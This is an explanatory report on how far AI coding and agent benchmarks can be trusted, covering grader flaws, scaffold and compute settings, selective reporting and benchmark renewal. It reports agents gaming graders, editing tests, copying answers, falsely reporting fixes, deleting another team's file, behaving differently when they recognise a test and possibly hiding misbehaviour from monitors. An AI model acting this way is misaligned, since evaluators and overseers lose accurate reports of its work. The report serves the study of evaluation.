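The audits of both benchmarks relied on engineers who studied the tests. Another way to check a grader is to show the software's maintainers the patches it accepted. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, did this for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, which maintainers merge into the main version if they approve.

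Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 gold patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

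Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had been too lenient. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and they fail only by a stricter standard than the one SWE-bench Verified uses. The models also had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches.

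METR also tested for the opposite error by showing maintainers patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This can be consistent with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether it had rejected one that a maintainer would accept. Many failed patches were probably wrong for other reasons as well. The sample was small, and the true rate could be as high as 19%. Still, the result suggests that unfair tests did not lower the scores of the 2024 and 2025 models by much. Unfair tests would matter more for later models, which fail fewer tasks for other reasons.

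METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the benchmark scores. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. It fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when the study included only models that led the field at release. These results give little support to one Hacker News commenter's claim that models in 2025 became better only at passing tests.

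Newer models still fall well short of maintainers' standards on harder work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades patches against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote. A patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other patches earn points for correctness and design. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Because patches can earn partial credit, these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

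## Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Agents can game a grader when what it checks (the tests pass) differs from what the evaluator wants (the bug is fixed). An agent might, for example, write code that gives the right results only for the inputs in the tests. Gaming the grader raises a model's score, unlike tests that reject correct work, which lower it.

CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center, distinguishes gaming the grader from finding an answer during the test, such as a later version of the software that already contains the fix. Many other researchers count both as reward hacking or cheating, which is one reason reported figures differ so much.

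### Why training by reward teaches shortcuts

Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in rewarded attempts more likely. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the reward for software tasks usually comes from hidden tests, because running them requires no human judgment. If a shortcut passes the tests, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

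Training reinforces shortcuts most on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task, 20 of them with a shortcut that always works. If its honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, shortcuts make up about 2% of the rewarded attempts. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, shortcuts make up about two-thirds. Training on those rewards then teaches the model to cheat, though nobody intended it to. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent exploits the measure used to judge it.

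Gui believes that current models learned to look for existing answers because their training environments contained some by mistake. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing models trained with and without such leaks. The habit may also spread beyond tests. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic research from August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

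### CAISI's review of agent transcripts

In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts of its earlier agent tests for cheating. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reports.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Fitted its answer to the tests | o4-mini: 5 |
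| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found a solution online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models, on several tasks |

Five models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified tasks once. CAISI found that in seven of the 2,490 attempts (0.3%), the agent passed the grader without doing the task. These passes raised o4-mini's score the most, but only by one percentage point.

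The other two benchmarks test hacking skills. In Cybench, an agent has to find a secret piece of text, and people who solved the same puzzles in past competitions have often published their solutions. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a known software flaw, and the grader checks for an effect on a target server, such as the server no longer responding. Several models caused the effect without exploiting that flaw, often on the same few tasks, so those tasks were probably badly designed.

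Attempts to pass without doing the task failed much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in the Cybench comparison tried to guess the secret text on at least one task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, which had no effect because the grader restores those files before marking.

Some of these attempts are hardly cheating, since an agent stuck on a puzzle loses nothing by guessing. Failed attempts are still informative, because the number of successes depends partly on how well the grader is protected. The number of attempts gives a better idea of what a model might do with a less protected grader. CAISI also warns that its search tool may have missed cases.

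### What a grader allows

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark, list its weaknesses and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Across all ten it found 219 flaws, which fall into a few broad groups:

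- The agent and the grader are not properly separated, or the agent has more permissions than it needs.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader runs or trusts material that the agent controls.
- The scoring rule is too loose, or the agent can influence a language model that acts as judge.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw can make nearly every task exploitable.

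Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because their weaknesses were in their basic design.

Three rounds brought the exploitable share below 10% on the four benchmarks that responded well (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though a more capable attacker still might.

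These results show how much gaming the graders allow, which may be much more than models actually do. BenchJack could pass nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified without solving it, but CAISI found only seven unearned passes in 2,490 attempts on the same benchmark. A benchmark that is easy to game can still give accurate scores if the models tested on it don't game it.

Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own records. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks by itself.

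### How often the models of 2026 try

The models in CAISI's review date from 2025 or earlier. Gui tested nine newer models on 20 difficult changes to large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Each model attempted each task three times, without network access and with all later versions of the code removed, so it could not look up the answer.

On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of eight models looked for an answer anyway. The two exceptions were simple jobs, correcting an email address and adding a label for an image format. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, never looked for an answer by Gui's standards.

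Gui's tables show attempts in 42 of the 80 combinations of model and task for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, not counting one case that Gui considers ordinary engineering. The models differed widely, from MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which made attempts on nine of the ten tasks, to Kimi K2.7, which made none.

These figures probably overstate how often models cheat in everyday use. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating and included some fairly innocent actions in the count, such as listing the libraries installed on the machine. The study left out OpenAI's models, which did not work with its software.

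Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published reward hacking rates for more of the leading models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also covers behavior beyond fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

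The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks that offer a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, and Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%, seven times its rate in Gray Swan's test. CAISI found the older model o3 reading newer code in 0.4% of its SWE-bench Verified attempts, while Wang and colleagues cite a METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Anyone reporting a cheating rate therefore needs to describe the tasks and what counted as cheating.

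### How test makers count attempts

Some new benchmarks report exploit attempts along with their scores. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It counts an exploit attempt when an agent's commands show that the agent is pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work, even if the attempt fails or the agent later undoes it. The agent does not have to state its intention, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

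Language models read all 2,912 trials for attempts to satisfy the grader without doing the task, and people checked every attempt that was counted. Thirty-eight trials, or 1.3%, contained such attempts. In the ten least clear-cut trials, agents reused published example designs when the task was to write a program that could handle new ones. Excluding these ten trials, the rate is 1.0%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, followed by two of the weakest models, Inkling and Beam 1.0. The other 11 models, including Grok 4.7, made only eight attempts in total. Grok 4.7 therefore made attempts in at most 4% of its 208 trials, far below its 50.9% in Gray Swan's test.

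No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because OWE-Bench grades the finished work on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. Eight other attempts earned some reward. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged.

Agents caused a much larger distortion by fitting their work too closely to the cases they could see, often without breaking any rule. Their solutions scored 18 points higher on average on visible cases than on hidden ones, and Argon's scored 35 points higher. If the benchmark had graded only the visible cases, Argon would have risen from eighth place to fifth. Grading on hidden cases prevented this, which checking transcripts for cheating would not have done.

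*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a running software system. A language model reads each of the 3,000 trials and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes mild behavior such as probing for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, meaning a strategy to pass the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit is successful if the trial also passes.

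The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. The table shows the ratings that four models gave to the same 2,272 trials.

| Judge | Attempt or exploit | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Fu and colleagues used Astra, the strictest of the four judges, for their main results, but they say the comparison does not show which judge is most accurate. The judges agreed more on how to rank trials by suspicion than on how to categorize them. Astra and Opus 5.5 put only 51% of trials in the same category, yet their suspicion scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. A single judge is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they cheat. The comparison also excludes trials that any of the four refused to judge, and Opus 5.5 alone refused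 696.

Judges also have to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used a fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent wrongly reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had run a check that succeeded just before the fault returned. Someone who read only the final reports might have taken these mistakes for lies.

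### How to score a discovered attempt

An evaluator who detects cheating can mark the attempt as a failure, accept it as a success or discard it. The choice mattered a great deal when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

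| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it considered none of the three results a robust measure of Sol's ability. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

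Each way of scoring cheated attempts biases the result differently. Suppose a model solves all 50 easy tasks in a test, and on the 50 hard ones it solves 10, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its score is 60% if the cheated attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is inflated because only hard tasks were removed. If the model could have solved a third of those tasks without cheating, as it did on the other hard ones, its true score would be about 67%.

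Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for a customer, who gets no useful work from a gamed test. It is riskier when testing for a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly. An evaluator can at least publish the score under more than one rule, as METR did. Removing the loophole and repeating the task gives a better answer, though it takes more time and money.

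The rule must also cover attempts to cheat that gained nothing. Cole and colleagues count these in the cheating rate but set a trial's score to zero only if the exploit reached the work they graded. This way, the score still measures engineering, and they report the cheating separately.

### When a model recognizes the test

One of the agents in Gui's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote in its reasoning that it was in "a benchmark setup" and so the fix might still be somewhere in the files. It looked for the fix, found nothing and went back to the task.

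Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

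This experiment measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, but the model may not do so unprompted while working. The evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on open models' answers.

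In *SayDo* (2026), a test of how safely models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but poured it after deciding that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

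peralice changed the prompt directly, by adding a sentence to one honeypot task that said it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the result covers a single task. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate on an obvious test of honesty will be poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

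Recognizing a test could therefore skew the results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks the test is about its conduct, or look harder for a shortcut if it thinks only the score matters. Li and colleagues add that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or behave worse because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognize. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and phrases typical of AI writing from Incident-Arena's instructions and gave agents only the information they needed. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also adjust its internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. The adjustment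 made the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

A model that never mentions the test may be no easier to assess. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch more serious problems. METR said it might worry more if later models showed much less bad behavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's test could reflect better training, better concealment or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier version, says of its own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does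 not establish reliability across settings."

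## How test settings and selective reporting change a score

The same model can get very different scores on one benchmark, even if it has had no access to the answers and doesn't exploit flaws in the grading. Its score depends on the scaffold, the tools, the time and computing power allowed, the number of attempts and the version of the test. Developers choose most of these settings for their own announcements and also choose which results to publish.

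### One model, many scores

Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek announced 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with one scaffold, but Brand and Denain measured 33% with theirs. In their tests, some models often failed to call the scaffold's tools correctly, which ended the attempt.

The table shows how far scores moved when one setting changed. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* and *Coding Agents Have Converged*, an audit of public SWE-bench results by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026).

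| Setting | Model and benchmark | Largest difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 29.8 points | Liu and colleagues |
| Limits on memory and processors | A Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
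| Memory limit | A Claude model on SWE-bench | 1.5 points | Anthropic |
| Programming interface | A MiniMax model on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents | 23 points | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |

The 29.8-point range is more than three times the 8.8-point gap between the first and thirtieth entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. But different teams submitted the nine scaffolds at different times, so the range also reflects how much work each team put in. Three submissions with the same scaffold name and the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of scaffolds where the better one depended on the model, so subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold can't correct the ranking.

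Other comparisons found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents with METR's own simpler scaffolds and found no significant difference for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

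A time limit can also make a slow scaffold look ineffective. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench with two scaffolds whose scores differed by 20 points. The gap closed when the agents had more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, more time reduced the gap from 30 points to 5.

Hardware limits can also change a score. Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware settings, from the recommended resources to no limit. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could install large software libraries and run demanding tests, and it solved more tasks. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

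Developers have even run different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, reports that OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks from o3-mini onward, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later all 500. If a model solved 382 of the 477 tasks, OpenAI would report 80%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81%. Anthropic also averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7, so chance affected some of its scores more than others.

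### One attempt or several

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model is expected to solve in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it is expected to solve at least once in k attempts. To estimate pass@k for a task, evaluators make n attempts, count the c successes and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its pass@1 on that task is 30%, its pass@2 is 53% and its pass@5 is 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

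Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with an even chance on every task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%. Most models are somewhere in between. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 17.9% and a pass@6 of 32.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, its pass@6 would have been about 69%.

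Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness when someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded, as with a proof that a computer can check. Otherwise, pass@1 is closer to what a customer gets. For work that must succeed every time, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends also reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

A result can also depend on many attempts even if it isn't reported as pass@k. Some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the one they rank highest. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. For o3, it used only eight answers. With either method, the model submits one answer per question but uses many times the computation of a single attempt.

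Even a pass@1 score from one run is uncertain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models with two scaffolds. The score for the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over settings concerns the FrontierMath score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said during a livestream that existing models scored below 2%, while o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power on each question. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

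Epoch AI offered three possible explanations: OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, used more computing power, or tested o3 on different problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change in problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25% on the earlier set means o3 solved 45 problems. If those problems all remained in the later set, solving them again would give o3 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every new one.

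Computing power is a more likely cause. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later result. OpenAI had therefore published a score close to 10% from the start, but the livestream featured the higher one.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computing power available. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the preview scored 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% at its higher one. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use.

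There was a similar gap with o3-mini, for which a change of model is a less obvious explanation. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32%, with a Python tool, to Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI again suggested that differences in scaffold, computing power and problems might explain the gap, and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

OpenAI's 25% figure came from a preview model tested under conditions that customers could not buy. Comparing it with rivals' 2% did not show how their models would have scored with similar resources. Chen did mention the heavy use of computing power, and none of this shows that OpenAI invented the figure.

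### Picking the best of many results

Selection can inflate a score even when every test uses the same settings. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all of which would solve 80% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Some variants will be lucky, and the developer publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected result is

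expected best score = true rate + standard error × m

where m is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | m | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

The best of the 20 equally good variants is therefore expected to score about 83.3%. The first few variants add a lot to the excess over their true score, and later ones add less. An excess of 3 points is often enough to take first place.

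In practice the variants' errors are correlated, because all the variants are tested on the same 500 tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, the excess from choosing the best of 20 falls from 3.3 points to about 1.8. The developer can remove this excess by testing the chosen variant again on new tasks.

Variants usually also differ in ability, so the highest scorer tends to be a better model, although part of its lead is luck because the test is noisy. Selection can also be open and impartial. For example, Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings in its capabilities index because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

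### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

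"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under false names on Chatbot Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 variants for the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found none from academic laboratories in that period.

To see what a company could gain, Cohere submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper reports it inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants.

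Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any provider could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that the identical models' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals.

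Arena is right about the intervals, since a gap of 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company exploits this random variation when it publishes the best of many results. Each rating in Cohere's experiment had a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would be expected to gain about 21 points by chance. Four times as many votes would halve both the error and the gain. The two sides' estimates therefore depend partly on how many votes each variant receives.

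New votes correct for luck but not for a model designed to please voters. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have been clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Meta had released a different version to developers. Arena considers it good for companies to find the variant that people like best. This is reasonable if a customer wants to know what voters prefer, but less so if the customer takes the rating as a measure of general ability.

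Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

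#### What Arena changed

Arena, which was called LMArena in 2025, has kept a public list of retired models since June of that year, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began to label scores from private testing "preliminary" until the released model had received enough new votes. An earlier version of the rule required 2,000 votes and applied only if more than 10 variants had been tested in parallel.

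This reduces the problem, but how much depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, an excess based on 3,000 votes would shrink by only 40% after 2,000 new ones.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also require a company that publishes a model's score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw them, so they can still choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit how many variants each company can test, for example to three at a time. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address selective publication.

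### Whether rankings survive a new test

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether years of choosing the best of many variants had inflated scores enough to make a benchmark almost worthless. It used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had studied intensely for nearly a decade. The team built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible, then ran a wide range of existing models on them.

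Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old pictures corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been adapting their models to the old test sets, later gains should have been smaller on the new pictures. The study therefore attributes the drop to slightly harder pictures, not to repeated use of the test. Reuse may have done so little harm partly because all the models were tested on the same pictures, so any luck in the choice of pictures was shared.

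The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k, where the leading models of 2024 largely kept their scores but some others dropped enough that they would change places in a close ranking. Leaked questions are also a bigger risk for language models than for image classifiers.

Evidence from revised benchmarks is more recent but less direct. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. However, most tasks were unchanged, so the rankings were likely to be similar. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing every task flagged as faulty from Terminal-Bench 2 dropped one agent from third place to seventh.

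SWE-bench Verified's rankings were less stable when researchers made its tests stricter. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.79 for 30 agents, compared with 0.98 for an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests. Since the tasks stayed the same, the change in order is better evidence of patches that the original tests should have rejected than of repeated use of the benchmark.

Rankings are also less reliable when the models' scores are close together. Liu and colleagues compared adjacent entries in the SWE-bench Verified top 30, task by task, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, they found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs.

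## How evaluators repair and replace saturated tests

When a benchmark stops separating the leading models, evaluators can correct its faults, keep replacing its questions or build a different kind of test. They can also combine scores from many tests, or have models attempt the same questions repeatedly to learn more from them. Each choice has drawbacks, and often new scores can no longer be compared with old ones.

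### Audits and numbered versions

Language models have made it much easier to look for faulty tasks, even in a benchmark that people have already checked carefully. For Terminal-Bench 2, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each of the 89 tasks, and an agent tried to cheat on every one. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor still found faults by giving Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asking it to rate the tests. The model gave 15 tasks low ratings. Ten of them had real problems, two were false alarms, and three were outside the reviewer's expertise.

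In one faulty task, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version of its code. The agent could read a folder containing copies of the finished files, and the tests checked only what the files contained, so it could pass by copying them without merging anything.

jonathanpgabor suggests releasing such fixes as a small numbered update, as software developers do, and rerunning models only on the changed tasks. A commenter who maintains benchmarks for a living replied that this is harder than it sounds. Companies withdraw old models, agent tests take a long time to run, and a test that keeps changing is less useful for comparing results over time. Version numbers don't remove that cost, but they do show readers which scores they can compare.

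A repaired test can also saturate quickly. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the problems in its hardest tier. The corrections made the scores more accurate without making the problems harder.

### Regularly renewed questions

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. LiveBench, which appeared in 2024, takes many of its questions from recent competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so evaluators can restrict a test to contests held after a model's training data ends. SWE-rebench uses an automated system to gather recent software repair tasks from GitHub.

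New questions prevent a model from reciting old answers, but developers can still train on the same style of question. Renewing a test also does not stop models from improving. When Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index, the top five models on LiveBench were only 1.1 points apart.

Adding questions steadily also leaves less time to check each one. jonathanpgabor reports wrong and inadequate tests in LiveCodeBench. Its successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, was meant to have better tests, but its public ones also let some incorrect programs pass. SWE-rebench takes its tests from the same kind of source as SWE-bench, so some of them probably also accept only one particular solution.

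Changing the questions also makes progress harder to measure. If a model improves by 5 points but the new questions are 5 points harder, its score stays the same. Evaluators can correct for this by running an older model on both sets of questions, if it is still available.

### The four features of the classic test

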